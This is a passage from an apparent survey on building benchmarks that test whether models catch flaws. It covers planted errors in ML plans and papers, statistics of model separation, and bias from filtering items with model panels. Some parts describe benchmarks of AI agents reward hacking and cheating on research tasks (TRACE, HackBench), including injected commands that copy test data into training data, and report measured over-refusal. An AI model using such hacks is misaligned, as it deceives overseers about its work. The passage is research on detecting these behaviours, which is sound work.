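*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that closely resembles the greenhouse example. A model reads two plans for the same machine-learning experiment and picks the sounder one. One plan describes an experiment from a published paper, and the other is a copy with one flaw. In the greenhouse, the original plan might be to choose the fertilized plants at random, and the flawed copy might be to fertilize the plants along the south wall.

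They made each pair in four steps:

1. A language model lists the facts of one experiment in the paper, including its data, controls and measurements. It marks anything the paper leaves open as unspecified instead of guessing.
2. The model turns the list into a plan, typically of about 1,050 words. Several independent checkers compare the list with the paper and the plan with the list, and a majority must approve each.
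3. The generator chooses a flaw from the list of facts before it touches the text. It then makes a small edit that introduces the flaw. The median edit changes 2% of the text, or about 20 words.
4. Four more checks decide whether the pair goes in. The edit must depart from what the researchers really did, change the experiment that someone would run, and be detectable without the paper. It must also leave no odd wording that gives the flawed plan away.

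A plan or pair that fails a check gets one repair, and the system drops it if it fails again. Choosing the flaw first makes the edit more likely to change the method and not just the wording.

Ebadian and colleagues also removed pairs that a group of models had solved, which left 1,858 pairs from 981 papers. They don't report scores for the pairs before this filter, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from the small edits and how much from removing easy pairs.

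Each model judges every pair twice, once with the sound plan first and once with it second, and gets a point only if it is right both times. Guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 declined 7.8% of the pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest, or 73.5% if the declined pairs count as errors.

Many models do better when the sound plan comes first, so the order matters. The next table compares Opus 5 with the older Opus 4.6 under three scoring rules. The last column corrects for guessing with the formula from the earlier discussion of scoring rules. Some figures are approximate, and the last row uses a sample of 1,000 pairs.

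| Task | Guessing | Opus 5 | Opus 4.6 | Gap | Gap corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the sounder plan in both orders | 25% | 78% | 43% | 35 points | 47 points |
| Pick it in one order | 50% | about 87% | 66% | about 21 | about 42 |
| Rate each plan alone, sound one must score higher | 50% | 69% | about 62% | about 7 | about 14 |

Every model found it harder to rate each plan on its own than to compare plans, but these two models' scores were much closer when they rated plans individually. The wide gap in the first row is partly due to scale, since correcting for guessing makes the first two rows similar. The gap also includes the effect of Opus 4.6's strong sensitivity to order, which is a different weakness from missing flaws.

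To check the labels, 92 people with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, one person per pair. Ebadian and colleagues chose mostly difficult pairs and then reweighted the results to match the benchmark. They estimate that 86% of the pairs are valid, with a 95% interval of 81% to 91%. When reviewers rejected a pair, they usually agreed that the edit had changed the method but saw the new version as a reasonable alternative, which is the risk with small faults described earlier.

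Harder pairs are less likely to be valid. Reviewers judged 66% of pairs valid when GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had all failed them, compared with 93% when all three had passed. Applying these rates to the whole benchmark suggests that about a quarter of the three models' errors fall on pairs without a clearly valid flaw, so better judgment could not close the whole gap between the best scores and a perfect score.

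The models had often noticed the flaw. When a model chose correctly with the plans in one order but not the other, its explanation for the correct choice named the planted flaw and gave the right reason 85.5% of the time. When models picked the flawed plan, they sometimes excused the flaw as standard practice or took extra detail as a sign of rigor. Telling Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that one plan contained a planted flaw raised their scores on a set of hard pairs. A builder can therefore make a test harder without changing the plans by asking which plan is better instead of which one is flawed.

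### Breaking a paper's main claims

A builder can also plant the error in a full paper, where the model being tested has to find it without a correct version to compare it with. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) did this with 623 machine-learning papers from a 2025 conference. The generator lists a paper's main claims, then changes one or more passages for each claim so that it no longer holds. The method has no fixed list of error types, so the generator can invent any kind that suits the paper.

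The generator then judges which of its errors are too easy. In a fresh session, it searches the altered papers for the remaining errors, and the system discards any that the generator finds. Xi and colleagues ran the whole process with two generators. The scores in the table are the shares of errors that five models found when each could name up to ten suspicious passages.

| | Errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Errors by GPT-5 |
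|---|---|---|
| Written | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Left after the generator removed easy ones | 3,373 (84%) | 1,722 (19%) |
| Left after it searched for the rest | 1,560 (39%) | 632 (7%) |
| In the benchmark, one per paper | 448 | 265 |
| Valid in a human check | 53 of 59 | 57 of 59 |
| Best and worst detection rate | 44.0% and 23.4% | 30.9% and 13.6% |
| *Range* | *20.6 points* | *17.3 points* |

All five models did worse on GPT-5's errors than on Gemini's. But GPT-5 removed about four fifths of its errors as too easy, while Gemini removed only about a sixth. GPT-5 may write harder errors, or it may apply a stricter standard for what counts as easy. Xi and colleagues note that they can't tell which from their results.

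GPT-5's errors were harder but didn't spread the models' scores further apart. When scores are already below 50%, harder items bunch them near zero, just as easy items bunch scores near 100%.

The spread in scores also depends on how many passages each model names. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5 found 39.1% of the errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 19.8%, but GPT-5 typically named nine passages per paper and Gemini only four. If only each model's top-ranked passage counts, the five scores lie between 5.2% and 9.0%. Most of the spread therefore appears only when models get credit for further guesses. The benchmark also has no unaltered papers on which to count false alarms.

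### Writing the whole faulty case

For TRACE, the set of coding sessions with and without reward hacks, a Claude agent wrote complete sessions instead of altering sound originals. As Deshpande and colleagues describe, the agent received one of 54 types of hack, searched the web for real incidents and wrote a session around that hack. For the honest sessions, it wrote something that looked like a particular hack but wasn't one. These near misses are useful because a model can't pass by flagging everything that looks suspicious.

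The labels depend on the reviewers because there is no original to compare with. Three software engineers accepted about 81% of the sessions. They rejected more sessions when the hack was a matter of judgment, such as making code needlessly complex to satisfy a target.

TRACE was hard when models judged one session at a time, with a best F1 score of 45% for detection. The 63% mentioned earlier came only when models saw several sessions together. But single sessions barely separated the six models, which all scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on a related measure for naming the type of hack. Seeing five sessions at once raised that score by about a third, probably because the models could contrast the honest sessions with the others. Comparing paired plans also made the task in Tampered ML easier.

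### Collecting faults nobody planted

Planted faults may differ from the ones people want to catch. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, therefore looked for hallucinations in real conversations. To build their benchmark, AuthenHallu, they took short English conversations from a public archive of a million chats from 2023, left out topics such as story writing where correctness is hard to judge, and sampled 400 conversations with two answers each. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%).

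This approach requires recognizing faults instead of writing them. Three annotators independently labeled the first 200 conversations, and their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect). A single annotator labeled the other 200. When one annotator's labels served as the answer key for another's, the average F1 score was 73.8%, a rough estimate of how well a careful human reader would do.

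The six open models scored between 38.5% and 63.9%. This spread is less useful than it looks, because a detector that flagged every answer would score 48%, better than the worst model and close to the three that scored 51% or 52%. The models also differed in how readily they flagged answers. Gemma 3 27B flagged 72% of the hallucinations and Mistral 7B flagged 28%, while their false-positive rates, calculated from the published figures, were about 28% and 8%.

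Ren and colleagues argue that deliberately induced hallucinations don't represent natural ones. This is plausible, but they didn't test the same models on both kinds, so their results don't show that natural hallucinations are harder to detect or separate models better. The collection is also becoming dated, because chatbots from 2023 made mistakes, such as slips in simple algebra, that are much rarer in current models.

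Some faults are too rare to collect in large numbers. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, wanted records of AI agents cheating on machine-learning research tasks. Agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it, and the cheating was of only a few types. Their benchmark, HackBench, therefore contains 41 records with natural hacks and 128 with injected ones.

A language model injects a hack by inserting commands into a real record, such as commands that add the test data to the training data. It then updates the later outputs that the inserted commands would have changed, so that the record remains consistent. Two other models check whether the commands are cheating and whether the record still makes sense, and people settle any disagreements. Because the builders know which commands were inserted, they can ask a detector to identify the exact commands, not just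 answer yes or no. The typical record has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of the hack.

| Model | Share of flagged commands that were hacks | Share of hack commands found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6% | 54.1% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7% | 54.6% | 52.5% |
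| GPT-5.5 | 55.2% | 57.9% | 50.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 44.7% | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

Scores span 33 points, but four models score within about 2 points of each other, far from both the ceiling and the floor. GPT-5.6 Sol reaches its score by flagging more commands than Opus 4.8 does. GLM-5.2 comes last even though it wrote the injected hacks, which fits the earlier observation that a model can build a problem it can't solve.

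The main results combine natural and injected hacks, so they don't show which kind is harder to find. GPT-5.6 Sol screened the records for candidates before people checked them, so the benchmark excludes any natural hacks it missed. Since every record contains a hack, HackBench also can't measure how often a detector would flag a record without one.

### Severe planted flaws and subtle natural ones

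*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct contrast between planted and natural flaws. It uses 1,099 papers, selected from 35,209 submissions to a machine-learning conference because their reviewers largely agreed about whether the work was methodologically sound. A model extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, but not its results. The tested models then judged whether each plan was sound.

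Twelve models approved 74.0% of the unsound plans on average, so their average detection rate, in this report's terms, was 26.0%. Ho and colleagues call the 74.0% figure the false-positive rate because they treat "sound" as the positive answer. A stricter prompt told the models to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong. The next table gives detection rates and false-positive rates for four of the twelve models.

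| Model | Standard prompt: detection / false positives | Strict prompt: detection / false positives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% / 25.4% | 100% / 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.2% / 5.2% | 94.4% / 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% / 2.8% | 72.2% / 33.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.0% / 0.6% | 39.3% / 23.9% |

Detection rates ranged from 2.0% to 64.6% with the standard prompt, a far larger spread than on most of the benchmarks in this section. Much of that spread reflects how easily each model approves a plan. The models were also compared on an F1 score that weighs sound and unsound plans equally. GPT-5.4 had the best score of the twelve models with the standard prompt and the worst with the strict prompt, when it rejected every plan.

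Ho and colleagues then took 100 sound plans and planted severe mismatches between the hypothesis and the experiment. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%, so it caught 99% of the planted flaws, compared with 64.6% of the naturally unsound plans. A benchmark builder who had used only planted flaws would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was almost perfect at this task. Because the test used only one model, it shows that the planted flaws were easier to catch but doesn't measure how well either kind of flaw separates models.

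The natural labels are less certain because reviewers judged complete papers, including results that the tested models never saw. This could explain part of the difference. To check, 12 researchers judged 327 of the plans without the results. On these plans, GPT-5.4's detection rate was 72.6% by the reviewers' labels and 75.4% on the plans where reviewers and researchers agreed, so disputed labels explain only a small part of the gap. Severity probably matters more than whether someone planted the flaw, since even the best models miss many of the small planted flaws in Tampered ML.

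### Labels, realism and cost

| Approach | What the label depends on | Realism | Example of the yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling easy steps | Checks on each step, or a program that runs | Mostly invented material | 500 arithmetic problems from about 2,300 starting problems, with 15 attempts at a continuation in each of three rounds |
| Editing a sound original | A record of the edit, and a judgment that it does harm | Real plans and papers with artificial faults | 713 altered papers from 13,179 errors |
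| Collecting natural faults | People's judgment of each case | Real faults, but only those that someone noticed | 1,099 plans from 35,209 papers |

No program can check an experiment plan, but a builder who edits one at least knows what changed and in which version. People still have to judge whether the change matters, which takes less work than searching a whole document for unknown faults. Editing also provides a matching sound case for every faulty one, which natural collections often lack.

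Each approach needs far more resources than direct prompting. Assembly and editing mostly use computing time, because the system calls a model many times for each item it keeps. Collecting natural faults uses more of the specialists' time, which is often scarcer. With CHASE, the builder also has to work out a new sequence of steps for each kind of task, which Patel and colleagues say takes repeated trial and error.

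There is less evidence that these methods separate models than that they make items harder. The CHASE reading test is the only one of these benchmarks that researchers compared with a directly prompted version on the same models and found to produce a clearly wider range of scores. The studies of natural faults included no such comparison. A benchmark builder could make one with little effort by prompting a generator for 200 flawed plans, introducing flaws into 200 real plans, and giving both sets to the same panel of models, along with sound plans from both sources.

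Adding stages isn't enough to make a test hard. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had an AI agent build tests of research ability over ten rounds. After each round, the agent received two models' scores and criticism from an automatic reviewer. When the agent chose its own subject, it produced a test on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0%. In another run, the reviewer flagged some tasks as textbook bugs, similar to the typical cases that direct prompting tends to return.

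Human direction made the tests harder when it was specific. One test asked whether authors' replies resolve peer reviewers' objections. Opus 5 scored 83.1% on the version built from a one-sentence brief and 65.9% on the version built from detailed instructions and a selection of real review threads. The experiment can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the real threads, and each test had only ten tasks. Direction also increased difficulty much more than it increased separation between models. Three other models scored 33 to 47 points lower on the test built with detailed directions than on the one the agent built unaided, but the gap between the highest and lowest of their scores grew only from 10 points to 12.

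## How can the answers of a panel of models steer the search for items?

A benchmark builder can use models' answers to decide what kinds of new items to generate. Suppose a generator writes 20 plans with uneven growing conditions and 20 with no control group, and a panel of models judges them all. If every model spots the missing control groups, the builder asks for more plans with uneven growing conditions. After several rounds, the builder has a large pool of plans and keeps those that best separate the models.

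Using a panel's answers to steer the search turns benchmark construction into an optimization problem. The builder chooses a number that a good benchmark should maximize, and a program proposes items, tests them on the panel and feeds the results back to the generator. The resulting test depends on which models were on the panel, which is a problem when the same models are later ranked on it.

### Searching for topics on which models differ

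Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, described an early system of this kind. It searches for topics, not single questions, and rates each topic with this formula:

objective = novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model, and separability is the mean absolute deviation of the models' scores. Novelty is high when the models rank differently than their scores on older tests would predict. It equals 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' actual scores and the scores a regression predicts from those older tests. A knowledge topic counts only if its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views, which is meant to keep out trivia.

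In each round, GPT-4 proposes five topics and writes 50 questions on each, using Wikipedia articles that the tested models don't see. For mathematics, it writes a program to compute the answer. A candidate model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, answers the questions, and GPT-4 uses the candidate's accuracy on each topic to look for harder topics. After eight rounds, 17 models answer the questions. The search then selects the topic with the highest objective value and generates 300 to 500 new questions on it. A run of the search costs about $15.

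The search uses only accuracy as feedback, because measuring separability and novelty requires answers from all 17 models. It therefore favors hard topics, and separability affects only the final choice. The next table gives separability in points. The middle column is for a version in which GPT-4 proposed topics without seeing any accuracies.

| Subject | Existing tests | AutoBencher without feedback | AutoBencher |
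|---|---|---|---|
| History | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Economics | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Science | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Other languages | 4.3 | not tested | 4.7 |
| Mathematics | 17.8 | not tested | 12.2 |

Separability rose by about one point on average in the first four subjects and fell by more than five in mathematics. The one-point rise is small relative to the noise, since separability has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points even with 300 to 500 questions. The effect on difficulty was much larger. In history, the best model's accuracy fell from about 90% to 56%.

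The Wikipedia articles mattered more than the feedback. When GPT-4 wrote economics questions without the articles, separability was only 0.4 points, lower than on the existing tests. The median model scored 95%, and the two best models answered every question correctly. This is some of the most direct evidence that questions written from a model's own memory produce scores clustered near the maximum, though it covers only one subject and models from 2023 and 2024. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues also mention LM-Examiner, an older system in which a model writes questions from memory. ChatGPT scored over 97% on LM-Examiner's questions and about 60% on AutoBencher's.

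### Three panels with different jobs

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) uses a panel's answers to choose individual items. It builds tests for four tasks: safety (refusing harmful requests), hallucination (answering factual questions correctly), over-refusal (helping with harmless requests that sound dangerous), and privacy (protecting personal details in a document).

The labels come from outside the models. The answers to the factual questions are in Wikipedia passages, and many of the harmful requests draw on a public collection of real AI incidents. For privacy, a program inserts invented names, phone numbers and other details into legal and medical texts, so there is an exact record of what a model should withhold. For the other three tasks, a new item enters the pool only if it belongs to the task, its source supports its label, and a language model judges its quality to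 be good enough.

Three panels then do separate jobs:

| Panel | Models | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B | Answer new items so that the generator can adjust their difficulty |
| Evaluation | Other Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters | Determine which items the final test includes |
| Testing | 24 models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash | Provide the published scores |

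After each of eight rounds, the system compares the steering panel's average accuracy with a target range and prompts the generator to make the next items harder, easier or about the same. For privacy, the system skips this loop and fills in fixed templates instead.

The evaluation panel then answers the whole pool. If a share p of these models pass an item, its difficulty is 1 − p and its separability is p(1 − p), the same quantity as in the earlier count of separated pairs. The selection objective is a weighted sum of difficulty, separability, distance from the other chosen items and distance from existing tests. Separability has the largest weight, 5. The system repeatedly adds the best remaining item, leaving out near-duplicates. It kept 1,768 of 4,656 candidate items on safety.

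Adding difficulty to the objective also rewards items that no model in the panel passes. If difficulty has a weight of 1 and we ignore the two distances, an item that a fraction p of the panel passes has a value of (1 − p) + 5p(1 − p). The value is highest, at 1.8, when 40% of the panel pass. An item that no model passes still gets 1.0, the same as one that 80% pass, even though it separates no models and is more likely to have a wrong label.

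### A score for stability and discrimination

Deniz and colleagues ran the whole process three times to see whether new items would rank the models in the same way. They measured *stability* as (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation between runs. If there are no ties, this is the share of model pairs that two runs put in the same order. *Discrimination* is the share of pairs whose scores differ by more than 1 point. The quality score Q is their harmonic mean:

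Q = 2 × stability × discrimination / (stability + discrimination)

| Task | Range on existing tests | Range on new items | Stability | Discrimination | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 14.1 points | 47.7 points | 0.966 | 0.942 | 0.954 |
| Hallucination | 50.7 | 46.5 | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.863 |
| Over-refusal | 27.4 | 32.2 | 0.927 | 0.874 | 0.900 |
| Privacy | 42.7 | 47.3 | 0.978 | 0.963 | 0.971 |

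A test can get a fairly high Q even if its rankings are random. A harmonic mean is close to zero when either part is, but random rankings don't bring stability close to zero. Two unrelated rankings agree on half of all pairs, which gives a stability of 0.5. A test with a discrimination of 0.95 and completely random rankings would therefore get a Q of 0.66. The values in the table are well above that.

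The 1-point threshold is also lenient. On the hallucination test, which has 1,281 questions, two models scoring around 90% would need to differ by about 2.3 points for an unpaired test to separate them. Raising the threshold to 3 points lowers discrimination on this test from 0.86 to 0.62. The high stability for privacy is also less impressive than it looks, because its three runs used the same templates with different invented personal details.

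Deniz and colleagues measured the effect of selection by comparing the chosen items with random sets of the same size from the same pool. Selection raised discrimination from 0.852 to 0.942 on safety and from 0.822 to 0.859 on hallucination. The models used for testing had no part in the selection, so these gains carried over to other models. The gains were small relative to the random sets' scores, so most of the discrimination was already in the pool. Choosing the hardest items did almost as well as the full objective on both tasks.

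Replacing the steering panel's three small models with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed how the new safety test ranked the tested models (τ = 0.93). This may mean that any reasonable panel steers the search well, or that steering has little effect. A run without steering would show which explanation is right.

### Larger gaps on new safety items

The range of scores widened most clearly on safety. GPT-OSS 120B handled 99.4% of the new harmful requests safely, while Llama 3.3 70B handled only 51.7%. By contrast, all 24 models were within 14.1 points of each other on aiXamine, a leaderboard of existing tests. But even on the new items, the strongest models still score close together near the maximum, with seven between 98.6% and 99.4%.

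The scores of the Gemma 3 family show how much a saturated test can hide:

| Model | Existing tests | New items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 93.3% | 93.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.5% | 91.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.4% | 84.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2% | 85.5% |

The smallest model was safer than the largest by 1.1 points on the existing tests and 8.3 points on the new ones. With 1,768 items, the standard error is about 1 point, so the 8.3-point gap is too large to be due to chance. When Deniz and colleagues read some of the answers, they found that the larger model often began with an ethical warning and then gave the harmful information anyway.

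The exact size of the gap is less certain. In an appendix that compares two automatic judges, the main judge rates only 13.5% of Gemma 3 27B's answers as safe, compared with 85.5% in the main results. Several other models also have much lower rates in the appendix, and the paper doesn't explain why.

On hallucination, the new items separated most models less well than the existing tests did. Two low scores, 46.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 74.2% for Gemma 3 4B, widen the overall range. The other 22 models scored between 82.5% and 92.9%, a range of about 10 points, compared with almost 27 points for the same models on the existing tests. Questions with numerical answers were the hardest, with an average error rate of 31.7%, compared with less than 9% for questions about years and historical periods.

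In the privacy results, no model protected personal details in more than 53.9% of cases, and performance depended heavily on how the request was worded. Models leaked the details 93.9% of the time on average when asked to reword a document, but only 14.9% of the time when the request took the form of a database query. GPT-5 mini leaked them in 93.4% of the rewording cases and in none of the database queries.

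Safety scores are also hard to interpret without over-refusal results, just as a detection rate is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate. Claude 3.5 Haiku handled 99.3% of harmful requests safely but helped with only 67.8% of harmless ones. Gemini 3 Flash helped with all the harmless requests but handled only 55.5% of the harmful ones safely. Across the panel, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But Claude Haiku 4.5 did well on both, handling 93.2% of harmful requests safely and helping with 96.8% of harmless ones.

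### A correlation near zero

The overall safety ranking on aiXamine had almost no relation to the ranking on the new items (τ = −0.016). Deniz and colleagues attribute this to *construct mixing*, which means averaging tests that measure different things. Seven of aiXamine's nine safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other two use software to look for harmful language in a model's output. The average of the seven refusal tests had a correlation of 0.67 with the new ranking, and the average of the other two had a correlation of −0.12, which is not significantly different from zero.

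Two tests can outweigh seven because the tests whose scores vary most have the most influence on an average. The Qwen 3.5 models scored about 42% on one of the language checks. Scoring 42% instead of 100% on one of nine tests lowers the average by 6.4 points, which is a large effect when most models' averages are only a few points apart. The paper attributes the low score to refusals, which leave little text to check, but that explanation seems incomplete because a refusal should normally pass a check for harmful language.

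The result also depends on the Qwen 3.5 family. The published scores give a τ of about −0.10 for all 24 models, but about +0.26 without the five Qwen 3.5 models. Deniz and colleagues repeated the comparison with HELM Safety, an independent leaderboard, using ten models, none of them Qwen. For these ten, even aiXamine's mixed average had a correlation of 0.47 with the new ranking. HELM's own average had a slightly higher correlation than its refusal tests alone (0.60 and 0.51), so HELM doesn't reproduce the main result. However, one HELM test of over-refusal had a clearly negative correlation, which supports the more general advice to report different kinds of safety test separately.

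### Rewriting items until several models fail

A builder can also start from an existing benchmark. *ArenaBencher* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to identify the skill behind each item and write five new versions that test it. GPT-4o also checks that each version has a correct answer. Three models, drawn from a panel of six, then attempt the versions. The three versions with the highest average loss, a measure of how badly the models did, become examples for the next round. After three rounds, the version with the highest loss replaces the original item.

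All six models then took the new tests, with these results:

| Test | Best model's error rate: original → new | Separability: original → new |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 9.9% → 41.4% | 15.2 → 12.2 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 31.4% → 47.0% | 8.5 → 7.2 |
| Harmful requests | 5.2% → 24.2% | 17.1 → 14.5 |

The items became much harder, but separability fell on all three tests, contrary to the abstract's claim that it improved. It fell because the objective favors items that every model fails. On GSM8K, the gap between the best and worst models was 45.7 points both before and after the rewriting, while the models in between moved closer to the average.

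Liu and colleagues also report a fairness score, which rises when the models fail similar numbers of items. For a given set of models, this score is exactly 100 minus the separability. Equal numbers of failures would be a sign of fairness if the models were equally able, but a benchmark for ranking models is supposed to show differences in ability.

### When the panel also takes the test

Choosing items by a model's answers changes what that model's score means. Suppose models A and B are equally good. Each passes 80% of the items, and their errors are unrelated. The builder starts with 100 items and keeps only those that A fails:

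| | Items | A passes | B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100 | 80 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| After filtering | 20 | 0 (0%) | 16 (80%) |

The filter has created an 80-point gap between two equally good models. The models disagree on 16 of the remaining items, always in B's favor, and 16 fair coin flips would all land the same way only about once in 33,000 tries. A paired significance test would therefore also point to a real difference, but the test is valid only if nobody chose the items by looking at the answers.

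The filter also lowers the scores of models related to A. If a third model from A's family also has a score of 80% and fails half of the items that A fails, it scores 50% on the filtered test. That test then ranks B first, A's relative second and A last, although all three are equally able. Keeping only the items a model passes has the opposite effect and gives that model 100%.

In practice, filters usually rely on several models, which weakens the bias but doesn't remove it. MMLU-Pro excludes questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly. One model's vote matters only when exactly four of the other seven are right. The question is then removed if the eighth model is right and kept if it's wrong. A model's vote can therefore remove only questions it answered correctly and keep only questions it answered incorrectly. *Which population does a benchmark ranking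 describe?* (Li, 2026) proves that under such a rule a model's vote can't raise its own score, as long as the same answers are used for selection and scoring.

Li then measured the penalty by drawing random panels from stored results. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, voting lowered a model's score by 4.1 points in a panel of eight and by 0.4 points in a panel of 96. On MMLU, it lowered the score by 6.5 points in a panel of eight and by 1.0 in a panel of 64. Even 1 point is a lot when the best models have nearly equal scores.

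Running the models again removes only part of the penalty. About a third remained when Li scored the models on answers to reworded BigCodeBench prompts. The penalty also reached models that weren't on the panel. Giving one family four of the eight seats instead of one lowered the scores of its other models by 0.66 points on average, compared with similar models from families whose number of seats hadn't changed.

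Llama 2 and its descendants made up four of the eight models whose answers were used to filter questions for MMLU-Pro. Li compared how models ranked on the full set of MMLU questions and on those that MMLU-Pro kept, and found 36 pairs of models whose order clearly reversed. In every pair, the model that fell behind on the kept questions was a descendant of Llama 2. Reviewers also removed questions after this filtering, so we can't tell from these data how much of the effect came from the choice of models.

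Filtering with a single model distorts rankings more. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four language tests with each of 18 models in turn. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the questions and dropped the questions that most of the classifiers got right. A tested model with the same base as the filter model usually lost several places in the ranking and never gained any. The strongest filter also brought the scores closer together. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering and none scored above 45% afterwards.

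### Filters collect wrong labels

A good model fails few correctly labeled items, so mislabeled items make up a large share of its failures. Suppose 3% of the labels on a yes-or-no test are wrong and the builder keeps only the items that a filter model fails. If the model judges 90% of cases correctly, it fails 2.7% of all items because the label is wrong and 9.7% because its own answer is wrong. About 22% of the items kept are therefore mislabeled. With a model that judges 98% of cases correctly, the share rises to 60%.

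Phang and colleagues found a pattern like this on two of their tests, for which five people had labeled each item. The stronger the filter model, the less those people had agreed about the remaining items. Some of these items may be ambiguous rather than mislabeled, but either way, a comparison of models on these items depends heavily on disputed answers.

Rewriting items until models fail carries the same risk, since models also fail questions that have no valid answer. In one case, ArenaBencher's new version of a word problem left out a time limit needed to solve it, and the automatic check missed the omission. Three annotators judged 96 of 100 new mathematics items to be correct, so such errors were only occasional.

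### Why the spread shrinks on new items

Choosing the items or topics with the largest spread also exaggerates the spread, even if no model is unfairly penalized. Suppose a builder tests two models on 20 topics, with 50 questions each, and both models have an 80% chance of passing any question. The standard error of the difference between their scores on one topic is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/50), or 8 percentage points. The largest of the 20 gaps will typically be about 17 points. If the builder picks that topic and writes 50 new questions on it, the expected gap on the new questions is zero.

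If the models really differ from topic to topic, part of the gap remains on new questions. Suppose the true differences have a standard deviation of 6 points. The observed differences then have a standard deviation of √(6² + 8²) = 10 points, and the largest of 20 is typically about 21. Their reliability is 36/100, so the gap on new questions should be about 0.36 × 21, or 8 points. With more questions per topic, the gap would shrink less. Comparing more topics would exaggerate the first estimate more.

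AutoBencher chooses topics in this way. It found that Gemini Pro, which ranked sixth on average on existing economics tests, came 16th on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. The objective rewards surprising rankings, so some of the surprise in the first 50 questions was probably luck. Testing the models on new questions about the same topic removes the luck that came from choosing the topic by its results.

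Deleting items that don't separate models widens the gaps between scores without adding evidence. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) rescored the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified using only the 209 of its 500 tasks that some but not all of the top 20 had solved. The scores spread out and three neighboring pairs changed places, but paired tests couldn't separate any of the 29 neighboring pairs before or after the rescoring.

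### Reducing the bias

The most important remedy is to build the test with one panel and score it on another. Phang and colleagues also advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the model that filtered it. The two panels should come from different model families, since a separate panel of closely related models can carry over some of the bias. A larger panel is only a partial substitute, because in Li's experiments it reduced the effect of a model's own vote but not that of its relatives' votes.

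If the builder can't leave any model families out of the panel, publishing a list of the panel's members at least lets readers look at their scores separately. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, filtered its items with models from five families. It compares 15 models from those families with three general models from other families. Only Claude Sonnet 4 was in both the filter and the test. Such a comparison can reveal a large bias, but a gap between the two groups may also reflect a real difference in safety.

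If the builder uses the panel's answers to choose a topic or a prompt and then generates new items without filtering them, lucky answers from the first round don't affect the scores. The choice of topic can still favor some models. When a builder does filter items, reporting every model's score before and after filtering shows how much the filter changed the ranking. Tampered ML does not report this comparison for its difficulty filter.

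The three systems apply these remedies to different degrees:

| Remedy | AutoBencher | SSP-Bench | ArenaBencher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models for building and testing | No, the 17 tested models also determine the topic | Yes | No, the same six models do both |
| Several families | Yes in the final choice, fewer in the search | Three, all of which also appear in the test | Three, with half the models from Llama |
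| New items after selection | Yes, on the chosen topic | Three full runs, each with its own selection | No |
| Scores before and after selection | No, only a comparison with existing tests and a version without feedback | Summary measures for random sets from the pool | Yes, for every model |

SSP-Bench goes furthest, but half of the 24 models it tests are newer Gemma, Llama or Qwen models, from the same families as models that helped select its items. Its builders chose items partly because Gemma 2 9B and 27B failed them, which could lower the scores of the larger Gemma 3 models more than those of the 1B model. This effect would have to be much bigger than the 0.66 points that Li measured to explain a gap of 8.3 points, and the newer Qwen models scored near the top even though older Qwen models helped select the items. Deniz and colleagues could check for the effect by publishing each Gemma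 model's score on a random sample from the unselected pool.

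## Can a benchmark spread models out and still measure the wrong thing?

An artefact can separate models as well as a real ability. If the length of a plan predicts its label, as in the earlier example, the gap between models that use this cue and models that don't can be too large to be due to chance. The gap can also recur on new plans from the same generator and with a different panel. The benchmark would then pass every statistical check described so far.

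Studies of hallucination and fallacy benchmarks have found real versions of this problem.

### A word comparison that nearly solves a hallucination benchmark

Many hallucination detectors use a model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing text. Their designers hope these numbers look different when the model is making something up. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods, most of them of this kind, on six collections of true and hallucinated answers.

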